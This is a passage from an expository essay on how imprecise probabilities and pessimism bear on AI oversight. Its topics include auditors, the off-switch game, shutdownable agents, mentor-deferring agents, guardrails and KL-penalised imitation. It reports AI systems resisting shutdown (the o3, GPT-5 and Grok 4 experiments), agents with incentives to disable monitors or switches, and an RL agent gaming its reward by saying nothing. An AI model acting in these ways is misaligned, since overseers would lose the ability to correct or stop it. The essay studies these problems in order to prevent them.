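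A good record doesn't always help the auditor either. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes *belief inertia*, in which a belief whose probability starts out ranging from 0 to 1 keeps that whole range after any inconclusive evidence, because its set of probabilities includes some too extreme for the evidence to shift. A system that started with this full range for whether the auditor is trustworthy would never learn to trust it from a good record.

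If the system cannot avoid the audit, the only harm is that it gives up plans that were worth carrying out. If it can switch off a monitor or delay a report, its aversion to information becomes a safety problem. The maximin agent described earlier gave up more than a precise agent to consult a supervisor, but that supervisor was known to be infallible.

### Information and commitment

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, regard such behaviour as a reason to deny that ambiguity aversion is rational. They published a later version of the critique in 2009. Their main example is an urn of 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the rest are red or yellow in unknown proportion. The agent bets on black or red and receives 10 if the ball drawn is either the colour it bet on or yellow.

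At the start, a bet on red is worth about 6.67, because red and yellow together have a probability of 2/3. A bet on black could be worth as little as 3.33, so the agent plans to bet on red. If it then learns that the ball isn't yellow, the probability of black is at least 1/3 but that of red could be 0, so it switches to black. An agent that foresees the switch would pay up to 3.33 to bet before learning whether the ball is yellow. An agent that doesn't foresee it might pay a small fee to keep the option of betting on red, then end up with the bet on black that it could have had for free.

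Al-Najjar and Weinstein count a choice as rational if the person who made it would not regret it once it was explained to them. They accept that a smoker may sensibly flush away cigarettes to resist a craving. But they argue that an agent that avoids information is protecting itself only from its own way of modelling uncertainty, which it could change instead.

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that the agent gives up information by betting early because this lets it act on its original preferences, not because it dislikes information as such. If the agent could bind itself to a plan in advance, more information would never make it worse off, because it could always plan to ignore what it learned. On this view, the agent gives up the 3.33 to commit itself to its original preferences.

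Siniscalchi's title refers to three things that cannot all hold at once: complete freedom to represent attitudes to ambiguity, *dynamic consistency* (the agent later carries out the plan it first judged best), and *consequentialism* (the agent's choice depends only on what can still happen). Siniscalchi thinks that which one to give up is partly a matter of taste.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein show what can happen without consequentialism. Suppose the agent receives the 10 for yellow only if it pays a fee first. With a fee of 3, its best plan is to pay and bet on red, which is worth 3.67. With a fee of 4, its best plan is not to pay and to bet on black, which is worth 3.33. If the agent then learns that the ball isn't yellow, it faces the same bets in both cases, but a dynamically consistent agent bets on red if the fee was 3 and on black if it was 4. Siniscalchi points out that the example doesn't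 depend on the fee, because a difference in what the agent would have received for yellow is enough to change its bet. He is still uneasy, because the agent seems to perceive different amounts of ambiguity after receiving identical information.

This makes AI systems harder to test, because a test that presents a decision on its own may not predict what the system does when it faces the same decision as part of a longer plan.

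In *Can Imprecise Probabilities Be Practically Motivated?* (2020), the philosopher Miriam Schoenfield challenges the idea that ambiguity aversion is sometimes desirable, which she identifies as the main practical reason for using imprecise probabilities in decisions. If she is right, an agent might still have imprecise beliefs because its evidence supports them, but a designer who mainly wants good decisions would need another reason to use them. *The Ambiguity Dilemma for Imprecise Bayesians* reports simulations in which imprecise agents performed worse than standard ones.

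Al-Najjar and Weinstein do allow that being wary of bets has one kind of practical benefit, because people who offer bets in real life often know more than the person they approach or can influence the odds. They think subjects in Ellsberg's experiments carry this habit into a setting where nobody can influence the draw. Siniscalchi doubts that so many subjects in so many experiments are making the same mistake. If Al-Najjar and Weinstein are right, a machine that faces opponents should be cautious, but a precise agent with a good model of those opponents would be cautious too.

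### The infra-Bayesian update

Infra-Bayesianism keeps dynamic consistency and gives up consequentialism. When an ordinary imprecise agent observes an event E, it discards the possibilities that E rules out and rescales each distribution so that the remaining probabilities add up to one. An infra-Bayesian agent leaves the remaining probabilities as they were and adds what its plan would have earned if E had not happened. If C is the original credal set, f is the act it is considering and g is its plan for the case where E is false, then the value of f after observing E is:

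V(f) = min { E_P(f × 1_E) + E_P(g × 1_notE) : P in C }

Here 1_E equals 1 if E is true and 0 if it is false, and 1_notE is the reverse. The full theory also rescales the result, which doesn't affect the agent's choice. Gilboa and Schmeidler published an equivalent rule in 1993, and Kosoy and Appel combined it with a theory of learning.

In the coin example, the agent's best plan at the start is to take the bet whether it hears that the coin and X agree or disagree. If it then hears that they agree, taking the bet contributes 2x − 0.5, and the bet it would have taken if they had disagreed contributes 1.5 − 2x, so the total is 1 for every value of x. If the agent refuses, only the 1.5 − 2x remains, which falls to −0.5 when x is 1. The agent therefore takes the bet as planned and has no reason to avoid learning whether the coin and X agree.

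The ambiguity cancels because any value of x that makes the bet worse after one answer makes it better after the other. The agent's choice therefore depends on an offer it can no longer receive. With the same evidence and the same bet in front of it, the agent would refuse if the bet had been available only when the two agreed, because taking it would have a lower expectation of −0.5 and refusing would be worth 0.

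An agent that sticks to its plan may also respond less to warnings. Suppose a machine's credal set contains two distributions and every mixture of them. Under the first, a false alarm sounds half the time, and continuing to work after it earns 10. Under the second, the alarm sounds 1% of the time and signals danger, and continuing loses 100. Stopping after an alarm earns 0, and the machine earns 20 whenever the alarm is silent.

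When the alarm sounds, an agent that updates each distribution separately compares −100 with 0 and stops. The infra-Bayesian agent calculates:

- **Continue:** 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15 under the first distribution, and 0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 20 = 18.8 under the second.
- **Stop:** 0.5 × 20 = 10 under the first, and 0.99 × 20 = 19.8 under the second.

The lowest value is 15 for continuing and 10 for stopping, so the machine continues. This is the better policy when judged from the start, because the second distribution makes the alarm very unlikely. A precise agent that began with equal confidence in the two distributions would also continue. But a designer who chose maximin to make the machine stop at a sign of danger would not get that behaviour here.

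Another solution is to change the credal set. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider's method, which Siniscalchi says is the most popular in applications, keeps consequentialism and uses only sets for which the original plan and the later choices agree. Such a *rectangular* set lets the probabilities after each possible observation vary independently. In the coin example, this would make the probability of heads range from 0 to 1 even before the agent hears anything. The agent would be consistent because it would refuse the bet from the start, but it would lose its knowledge that the coin is fair.

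For the auditor who is right between 60% and 90% of the time, a rectangular set allows predictions of success and predictions of failure to differ in accuracy. If each prediction is equally likely, the plan's overall chance of success now lies between 0.35 and 0.65. The lowest expected value of going ahead without an audit is 0.4, compared with 0.7 for going ahead only after a prediction of success, so the agent wants the audit.

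| Agent | Attitude to the audit | After a prediction of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Precise, auditor right 80% of the time | Pays up to 0.1 for it | Stops |
| Maximin, plans ahead and updates each distribution | Pays up to 0.3 to avoid it | Stops |
| Infra-Bayesian, same credal set | Pays nothing either way | Goes ahead |
| Maximin, rectangular set | Pays up to 0.3 for it | Stops |

The infra-Bayesian update removes the incentive to avoid this auditor, but it doesn't make the agent follow the auditor's advice. An infra-Bayesian agent that started with the rectangular set would also pay for the audit and stop if the auditor predicted failure.

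## Whether an ambiguity-averse agent defers to people

A person who can switch an AI system off has more power over it than the auditor, who could only advise, so the system may have a reason to disable the switch. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a robot would choose to leave the switch alone. They concluded that the robot should be unsure what people want, and should treat being switched off as evidence that it was about to do something they didn't want.

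### The off-switch game

The robot in the game aims to do what is best for a person, but it doesn't know U, the utility that its planned act would have for her. It can act without asking, which is worth U, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also defer, by proposing the act and waiting for her decision. Deferring is worth U if she lets the robot go ahead and 0 if she switches it off.

Suppose the person never makes mistakes, so she allows the act exactly when U is at least 0. Deferring is then worth U or 0, whichever is larger. It cannot turn out worse than acting or switching off, so its average cannot be lower under any distribution P:

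E_P(max(U, 0)) ≥ max(E_P(U), 0)

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of an AI assistant, Rob, that considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks her utility is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice has a 60% chance of agreeing, and her average utility when she agrees is 30, so asking is worth 18. If the range is instead −10 to 90, Rob is 90% sure that she wants the hotel, and asking is only slightly better than booking (40.5 against 40).

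The result still holds if a credal set replaces Rob's single distribution. Deferring does at least as well as acting or switching off under every distribution in the set, so its lower expectation is at least as high as theirs. It is strictly best if every distribution gives some probability to the act being good and some to its being bad. But if the act is certain to be bad under one distribution, deferring and switching off both have a lower expectation of 0, so they tie under the maximin rule.

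Neth argues that imprecise probabilities remove the guarantee, because ambiguity-averse agents sometimes avoid information. That problem doesn't arise when the person never makes mistakes. If she says yes, U is at least 0 under every distribution, and if she says no, it is below 0 under all of them.

The guarantee does depend on the robot's goal, since the paperclip maker described earlier would gain nothing by letting a person veto its plans.

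### When the person can be wrong

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the child an off switch, because its choices are reliable and the child's are not. In their model, a fallible person allows an act worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 5, she wrongly blocks an act worth 1 about 45% of the time, but an act worth 10 only about 12% of the time.

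A confident robot might not ask a person what she wants if there is even a small chance that her answer will mislead it. Neth calculates that when Rob is 90% sure, it books the hotel without asking if that chance is above about 1.2%. Alice might lie, for instance, or deceive herself about what she wants. Even a perfectly rational person can make a bad decision if the robot knows something she doesn't, and *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that a robot with private information may avoid letting her switch it off.

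Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, showed that the robot's choice depends on five statistics of its beliefs about the act and the person. A simpler game with invented numbers needs only two. Suppose the act is worth 10 with probability q and −10 otherwise, and the person makes the wrong decision with probability e. Then:

Acting: 10q − 10(1 − q) = 10(2q − 1)

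Deferring: 10q(1 − e) − 10(1 − q)e = 10(q − e)

Deferring beats acting when e is below 1 − q, and beats switching off when e is below q.

| Agent | Acting | Deferring | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise, q = 0.9, e = 0.2 | 8 | 7 | Acts |
| Maximin, q from 0.6 to 0.95, e = 0.2 | 2 | 4 | Defers |
| Precise, q = 0.7, e = 0.2 | 4 | 5 | Defers |
| Maximin, q = 0.7, e from 0 to 0.4 | 4 | 3 | Acts |

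Ambiguity about the act favours deferring. The maximin agent uses the lowest value of q, and a fall in q lowers the value of acting twice as much as it lowers the value of deferring. Ambiguity about the person favours acting, because it lowers the value of deferring and leaves the value of acting unchanged.

The contrast between the first two agents is partly due to the precise agent's confidence. A precise agent that used the midpoint of the range, 0.775, would also defer (5.75 against 5.5). But if the person erred 30% of the time, this agent would act (5.5 against 4.75), while the maximin agent would still defer (3 against 2). A precise agent with q = 0.6 would make the same choices as the maximin agent.

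When both numbers are ambiguous, the robot may switch itself off rather than act or defer. If q is between 0.3 and 0.9 and e is between 0 and 0.4, the lower expectation is −4 for acting and −1 for deferring, so a maximin agent switches itself off. A precise agent that uses the midpoints, 0.6 and 0.2, defers. A designer who wants a maximin agent to consult people therefore has to give it good evidence that people are reliable, as well as doubts about its own plans.

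In these calculations the person's decision is final. Neth points out that "deferring" could also mean hearing the answer and then deciding for oneself. In that case, a maximin agent can differ from a precise agent with a pessimistic prior. At q = 0.7, the maximin agent prefers to act without asking, as it did with the fallible auditor, and so does a precise agent with e = 0.4. If the person objects anyway, the precise agent ignores her, because the act still has about a 61% chance of being good. A maximin agent that updates each distribution separately stops, because she might never err, in which case the act is certainly bad.

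### Uncertainty about what people want

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove results about each of the three topics in the title, none of which is the same as ambiguity aversion.

In their version of the game, the person first sends the robot a record of her choices, and the robot uses it to estimate her utilities. The robot then takes a new action, keeps the status quo or defers to her. If it is certain of her utilities, it should never defer to someone who makes mistakes, because deferring sometimes leads to the worse option. If it is uncertain, it should always defer to someone who never makes mistakes, and sometimes to someone who does. In 1,000 simulated games, a robot that kept only its best estimate of the person's utilities never deferred, while robots that kept a probability distribution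 sometimes did.

The uncertain robots were precise agents, each with one distribution over the person's possible utilities. These results therefore favour uncertainty over point estimates, but they don't compare imprecise beliefs with precise ones. Benavoli and colleagues reject the criticism that AI systems should learn with sets of probabilities, arguing that ordinary Bayesian learning can discover that a *person* has imprecise beliefs or incomplete preferences.

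### Incomplete preferences

An agent's preferences are *incomplete* if, for some pair of options, it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. A small improvement to one option would make an indifferent agent prefer it, but an agent with incomplete preferences over the pair can still lack a preference after the improvement.

Incomplete preferences are different from imprecise beliefs. A maximin agent has imprecise beliefs but complete preferences, because it can rank any two acts by their lower expectations. Conversely, someone choosing between two careers may know exactly what each would be like and still be unable to rank them. Under maximality, imprecise beliefs can make preferences incomplete, because a wide credal set can leave an agent unable to rank two acts, though more evidence might then let it do so.

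Benavoli and colleagues consider a person who cares about two things and has no fixed way of trading them off. For example, a shop worker might score an immediate refund 9 for goodwill and 3 for cost, and score asking for the item back 5 for goodwill and 8 for cost. If forced to choose, she might weight the two equally one day and ask for the item back (6.5 against 6). The next day she might put 60% of the weight on goodwill and give the refund (6.6 against 6.2). A robot that assumes she has a single utility function will treat her changing choices as mistakes, and a robot that is certain of her utilities won't defer to someone who makes mistakes. Developers commonly train language models on forced choices between two answers, which Benavoli and colleagues call "flawed from the start".

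Benavoli and colleagues' solution is to let people say that options are incomparable. The robot then keeps a separate score for each thing the person cares about, and rules out an option only if another beats it on those scores. They state that this robot never rules out deferring to a person who doesn't make mistakes.

But the robot may still be free to act without asking. Suppose the shop worker's status quo is to ask for the item back, and she departs from it only for something better on both counts. The robot could give the refund without asking, because neither option is better than the other. Benavoli and colleagues say that a robot in this position takes no action, but that conclusion requires a further rule.

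The claim also fails for some uncertain robots. Suppose a new act is equally likely to be 10 better for goodwill and 1 worse for cost, or 1 worse for goodwill and 10 better for cost. The person would keep the status quo either way, so deferring gains nothing, while acting without asking gains 4.5 on each count on average. Deferring is therefore ruled out, because acting is better on both counts. The same can happen with the bell-shaped distributions used in the paper. If the two gains are independent, each with a mean and standard deviation of 1, acting is worth 1 on each count and deferring about 0.91.

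### Giving shutdown absolute priority

With ordinary utilities, enough small gains can outweigh any large one. This *Archimedean* property makes obedience hard to guarantee. If a robot values obeying a shutdown order at 100 and each completed task at 10, it will disobey when that lets it complete eleven tasks. Giving obedience a larger value only increases the number of tasks needed to outweigh it. Giving it infinite value would leave the robot unable to distinguish good work from bad, because every option that involved obeying the order would have the same infinite total.

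Benavoli and colleagues instead use a *lexicographic* utility, which ranks options by obedience first and considers the task only to break ties. They prove that a robot with this utility never blocks a shutdown the person has ordered and never causes one she hasn't, while its preferences about tasks stay independent of its preferences about shutdown. The value of shutting down has to depend on her order, because no fixed value could make shutting down better than running when she wants the robot off and worse when she wants it on.

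Absolute priority for obedience is awkward when outcomes are uncertain, because the robot would give up any amount of useful work for a tiny increase in its chance of obeying. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with a rule against killing, which would forbid driving if taken literally. They think shutdown is easier to handle because the order is clear and engineers can prepare for its effects.

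The robot might also interfere before the person gives the order. It satisfies the obedience requirement equally well whether she tells it to stop or lets it continue, so which it prefers depends on the task. If it can achieve more by running, it has a motive to keep her from telling it to stop. The proof takes her order as given and doesn't address this motive, and Benavoli and colleagues leave choices over time to future work.

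### Agents with no preference about when they stop

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes removing an agent's motive to influence shutdown by training it to have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST). A trajectory is the whole course of events up to shutdown. For example, an agent that collects coins would prefer two coins to one if both trajectories lasted five steps, but it would have no preference between a two-step trajectory and a five-step one, however many coins each contained. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is.

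Indifference would not be enough. An agent indifferent between one coin in two steps and one coin in five steps would prefer two coins in five steps to one coin in two steps, so it would have a reason to stay on. The proposal relies on gaps in the agent's preferences, not on ambiguity, so the agent could know that its chance of an early shutdown was exactly 30% and still have no reason to change it.

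Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents with a reward that penalises them for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length. This encourages an agent to vary the length at random while doing as well as it can within each length. They also tested language models in a new setting, where the models could pay to influence when shutdown happened. Training reduced the average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. Paying was the Qwen model's most likely choice on 59% of prompts before training and 1% afterwards. This is early evidence that the training carries over to new situations, although the remaining probabilities are far from zero.

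One objection to incomplete preferences is that they expose an agent to a sure loss. A POST agent might swap two coins in a short trajectory for a long trajectory, then swap the long trajectory for one coin in a short trajectory, without acting against a preference. It can avoid this by refusing any option worse than one it has already given up. Like an infra-Bayesian agent, it then makes choices that depend on options it no longer has.

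Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that neutrality about length makes agents less useful. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in two steps, or press a button that extends its run to five steps and collect two. An agent trained to be neutral chooses each length half the time and averages 1.5 coins, while an ordinary agent always presses the button. If the longer run offered 1,001 coins, the neutral agent would average 501. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness doesn't capture this loss, because it compares the agent only with the best possible result for each length. Thorstad notes that they are aware of the problem. The loss arises only when the agent can influence how long it runs, but this could include cases where people would want it to keep running to finish its work.

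Thorstad also doubts that developers need to accept this drawback. A request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, so an agent that cares about people's preferences has a reason to comply, as in the off-switch game. He discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided a shutdown 88% to 95% of the time to finish a set of maths problems. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Unclear instructions may therefore have caused much of the resistance, but a test with maths problems is weak evidence about a system that has a great deal to lose by stopping.

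## Proofs that a pessimistic agent avoids unprecedented events

The robot in the off-switch game defers because a person may know better. Cohen and Hutter's agent also defers, but it does so when it cannot rule out a disaster. Cohen and Hutter prove that if the agent is pessimistic enough, it will almost certainly never be the one to cause something that has never happened before. The result applies to good events as well as bad ones, so nobody has to tell the agent which events are disasters.

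### How the agent decides

The agent acts, receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and then acts again. It has a list of *world-models*, possibly infinite, each of which predicts the next observation and reward from everything that has happened so far. Every model starts with some prior weight, and the agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule. At each step:

1. It ranks the models by posterior weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses.
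2. It finds the policy with the best worst case over that set. A policy's value under a model is its expected future reward, with later rewards counting for less, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to their posterior weights, and calculates what the mentor would earn if both were right.
4. It asks the mentor to act if that figure beats its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if its own worst-case value is 0.

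Suppose four models have posterior weights of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02. With β = 0.85 the set contains the top two, with β = 0.95 the top three, and with β = 0.99 all four. A higher β therefore makes the agent more pessimistic.

The set serves as a credal set. Making it convex by adding every weighted average of its members would not change any policy's worst case. But the agent begins with a single prior and uses the posterior weights to decide which models belong in the set. A model that keeps predicting badly drops out, so the agent avoids belief inertia. Once the set is chosen, the agent ignores the weights and considers only the worst case.

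### The theorem

An event E is a set of histories that each end with an action. For a cleaning robot, E might contain every history in which the robot has just mixed bleach with ammonia. The theorem covers the agent's whole lifetime. With at least the following probability, the agent never causes E for the first time:

1 − (1 − β) / (c_E × w(μ))

Either the mentor takes the action that first brings E about, or E never happens.

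Here μ is the true environment and w(μ) is the agent's prior weight on it. The model μ_E matches μ exactly until E happens, then predicts a reward of 0 forever. The constant c_E is the ratio of their prior weights, w(μ_E)/w(μ).

The theorem also requires that a computer program could check, within certain limits on time and memory, whether E has happened, and that the agent's list include every world-model that runs within related limits. Together, these requirements ensure that the twin is on the list. Nobody has to write the checking program or know what E is.

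### Why the twin blocks the event

Until E happens, the true model and its twin give the same probability to everything the agent observes, so the twin's weight stays at c_E times the true model's.

The true model's weight is also unlikely to fall far. For any number k above 1, the probability that it ever falls to 1/k of its starting value is at most 1/k. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a fair bet. If large moves were more common, a bettor could make money on average by waiting for one.

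The models outside the agent's set have a combined weight of less than 1 − β, so the twin is in the set whenever its own weight exceeds 1 − β. The twin can drop out only if the true model's weight falls to (1 − β)/c_E. The probability of this is at most (1 − β)/(c_E × w(μ)), which is the failure probability in the theorem.

While the twin is in the set, any policy whose next action would cause E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent chooses another policy if one has a positive worst-case value. If no policy does, the mentor acts.

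For example, suppose a new act is worth 0.9 under the true model and 0 under the twin, while a familiar act is worth 0.6 under both. The pessimistic agent chooses the familiar act. A precise agent that considered the twin a hundredth as likely as the true model would value the new act at about 0.89 and choose it.

### How pessimistic the agent has to be

Suppose the true environment has a prior weight of one in a million, c_E is 0.01, and the designer accepts a 5% chance of failure. Then:

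1 − β = 0.05 × 0.01 × 10⁻⁶ = 5 × 10⁻¹⁰

The agent must therefore set β to 0.9999999995, leaving out at most one part in two billion of its belief. Cohen and Hutter note that β could be less extreme after an initial period of mentor-led actions, because the agent could then use its posterior as the new prior. If that period raised the weight of the true environment to 0.5, β could be 0.99975, leaving out at most one part in 4,000.

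The value of c_E matters even more. Many formal models use a prior that halves a model's weight for each extra bit in its program. With such a prior, c_E = 0.01 requires a description of the event that is shorter than seven bits. If the description took 100 bits, about as much information as a dozen characters of text, c_E would be around 8 × 10⁻³¹. Even with a weight of 0.5 on the true environment, 1 − β would have to be about 2 × 10⁻³². Because c_E depends on the length of this description, a designer cannot calculate how much pessimism would prevent a disaster they cannot describe.

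This weakens Cohen and Hutter's informal argument that the agent would outperform a human mentor. They suggest that people often miss patterns that their own observations make 99% certain, and that a 99% pessimistic agent would exploit those patterns. With β at 0.9999999995, the agent could reliably exploit a pattern only if it were almost completely certain of it.

### Whether the agent remains useful

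Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's own policy eventually matches or exceeds that of the mentor's, while the probability of asking the mentor falls towards zero. Pessimism therefore doesn't leave the agent permanently idle or dependent on the mentor.

The comparison with the mentor starts from whatever situation the agent is already in. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) object to guarantees of this kind because an agent can satisfy them after ruining its environment. If every action is then equally bad, the agent does as well as the mentor would. For Cohen and Hutter's agent, protection against such ruin has to come from the safety theorem.

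A coin-flip example shows how the agent can differ from its mentor. The mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, even though heads earns 1 and tails earns 0.5. However high β is, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run. An observer would eventually become 99% sure that the agent's choices did not come from a fair coin, which would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice.

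The observer has never been sure before, so becoming sure is an unprecedented event. If β is high enough, the theorem implies that the mentor, not the agent, probably makes the choice that finally convinces the observer. But the agent's earlier choices had already made that outcome inevitable. The theorem limits who takes the last step towards an event, and a mentor who would never cause a disaster alone might complete one that the agent had almost brought about.

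### What the proof assumes

The true environment must be on the agent's list, an assumption that infra-Bayesian learning theory is meant to relax. The performance results also require the agent to have a model of the mentor's true policy.

The mentor must avoid the disaster, even in situations that the agent has created. Every action by the mentor also sets a precedent. If a mentor once switches off a smoke alarm to change its battery, the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent won't switch it off. "Switching off the alarm while something is burning" would still be unprecedented, but it takes longer to describe, so c_E is smaller and protection requires a higher β.

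Real rewards must stay above some positive number, so that the agent always considers a reward of 0 possible but never receives one. A designer could usually ensure this by rescaling rewards to run from 0.1 to 1.

A more serious weakness is that the performance results set no limit on how long the agent might rely on its mentor before becoming useful, although the safety guarantee applies from the first step. Cohen and Hutter explain that regret bounds are impossible in fully general environments because some mistakes are irreversible. They also offer no practical algorithm for a powerful agent, since it would have to compare an enormous number of world-models.

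Finally, the agent avoids helpful unprecedented events as well as harmful ones. If a kitchen catches fire and the robot has never used an extinguisher, using one is unprecedented, so a sufficiently pessimistic robot leaves it to the mentor, which is safe only if the mentor can respond in time.

### How much of the work the credal set does

An agent that always let the mentor act would satisfy the safety theorem without any credal set. The set helps the agent decide when to stop asking the mentor. But without a mentor, every action might have the same worst case, as in the meteor example. Every action is new at first, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent depends on the mentor to show it which actions are tolerable.

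*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proves a similar guarantee for a precise agent. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for a reward as low as −L, where L is large. Once the agent has been getting good rewards, it therefore believes that trying something new could lower its reward far more than raise it. It lets a mentor act whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below, and at random times that become less frequent.

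If the twin in the example of the new and familiar acts predicted −L instead of 0, the precise agent would choose the familiar act once L reached 30. A large enough penalty has the same effect as taking the worst case, even though the agent still thinks the twin is only a hundredth as likely as the true model.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that their agent never causes an event before a mentor does if the penalty L is at least 2^(K + C), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event and C is a constant. Each extra bit doubles the necessary penalty, much as it halves the permitted value of 1 − β in the earlier theorem. But their guarantee has no failure probability and doesn't depend on the weight of the true environment, and they describe Cohen and Hutter's bound as looser. The safety proof uses only the agent's prior, so it would hold even if the true environment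 were missing from the agent's hypotheses, although the performance proof needs it to be included.

Unlike Cohen and Hutter, Ebtekar and Cohen give a rate for the agent's performance. The agent does nearly as well as its best mentor on all but roughly T^(2/3) of its first T steps. However, the bound grows with the square of L. If L is a million and the true environment has a weight of one in a million, the bound guarantees nothing until the agent has taken more than 10⁴¹ steps. The agent might learn much faster in practice, but nobody can test this because the agent is not computable.

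Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent also blocks unprecedented events that are harmless. The agent might build a successor that lacks its restraint, and a mentor might then be unable to stop the successor.

Their result is strong evidence that this kind of caution doesn't require a credal set. Both designs require a trustworthy mentor and a designer who chooses a number extreme enough to cover disasters nobody has described.

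### Bounding harm by the worst plausible theory

A credal set can also be used to check another system's actions, as in Dalrymple's gatekeeper. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) study a guardrail that blocks an action if any plausible theory of the world gives it too high a probability of causing harm. A theory counts as plausible if its posterior weight is at least α times the total weight of that theory and every theory ranked above it.

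For example, three theories might assess a proposed action as follows:

| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.60 |

The average probability of harm is 0.025. With α = 0.05, theories A and B are plausible, and the worst-case probability of harm is 0.05. Lowering α to 0.01 makes theory C plausible too and raises the worst case to 0.60. A guardrail that blocks actions with a probability of harm above 0.10 would therefore allow this action if it used the average or the worst case with α = 0.05, but would block it with α = 0.01.

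Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is below δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true risk never exceeds the guardrail's worst-case estimate. Like Cohen and Hutter's proof, theirs relies on the fact that the true theory's weight is unlikely to fall far below its prior value. It doesn't need a mentor, because the guardrail only has to refuse actions.

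An experiment tested the guardrail on a simulated ten-armed slot machine that explodes if a reward exceeds a threshold. The agent knows ten yes-or-no features of each arm but not which features raise the reward. Over 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps, the experiment compared the worst-case guardrail with a precise one that used the average probability of harm.

When α was close to 0, the worst-case guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. At middling values, it performed much like the precise guardrail, sometimes with less reward and more explosions. The precise guardrail prevented every explosion when its threshold was strict enough, so the experiment gives no clear reason to prefer the worst-case guardrail. Because the 1,024 possible combinations of features are equally likely at the start, a 95% guarantee would require α below about 0.00005,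 towards the end of the scale where the worst-case guardrail becomes extremely conservative.

The worst-case approach may help more when someone could tamper with the evidence. A theory that predicts harm and one that predicts only *recorded* harm fit the data equally well until the recording system fails. A small enough α keeps both theories in the set, so the guardrail could block the first attempt to interfere with the records, provided tampering is harmful under the theory of real harm.

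In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) later proposed going back to a single distribution, with a predictor trained to approximate one Bayesian posterior. A guardrail consults this predictor before the wider system releases an answer. Training never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its predictions. To be dangerous, it would have to understate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and they argue that training is unlikely to produce this by accident.

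Their argument concerns hidden goals in the predictor, not errors in the posterior. It leaves open whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards, and does not cover harm from honest mistakes caused by a lack of data. In the three-theory example, a perfectly honest predictor would put the probability of harm at 0.025 even if theory C were true.

### Imitating a trusted person

Developers often limit a language model's behaviour during reinforcement learning by penalising it for departing from a base model that imitates people. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is large when the trained model often does things that the base model would rarely do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that this penalty gives little protection in new situations if the base model is an ideal Bayesian imitator.

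An open-minded imitator cannot be sure what a person would do in a situation it has never seen, so it gives some probability to acts the person would never choose. If it gives such an act a probability of 1 in 1,000, an agent that always takes that act in that situation has a KL divergence from the imitator of ln 1,000, or about 6.9. The agent's KL divergence from the person's real behaviour would be infinite.

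Cohen and colleagues found a similar weakness in an experiment with the language model Mixtral. They trained an agent to play a teacher and rewarded it for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies. The agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's teaching better than the agent's 85% of the time when the agent had a KL budget of 10 for a whole conversation, and 89% of the time when the budget was 20.

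The proposed solution is a pessimistic imitator. It gives each act the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person assigns to it, and uses the remaining probability to ask for help. If one model gives acts A and B probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives each 0.5, the imitator chooses A with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.3, and asks for help with probability 0.2. As long as the true model of the person is in the set, the imitator never gives an act more probability than the person would. A limit on KL divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as strict as the same limit on KL divergence from the person.

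Unless it matches the person exactly, a single probability distribution must give some action a higher probability than the person does, because both distributions add up to one. The credal set therefore has a clearer role here than in Cohen and Hutter's agent. The design still relies on someone to answer the requests for help, although the probability of asking falls to zero over time. The experiment tested only the ordinary penalty, because nobody had a practical way to build the pessimistic imitator.

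### Asking for help without a credal set

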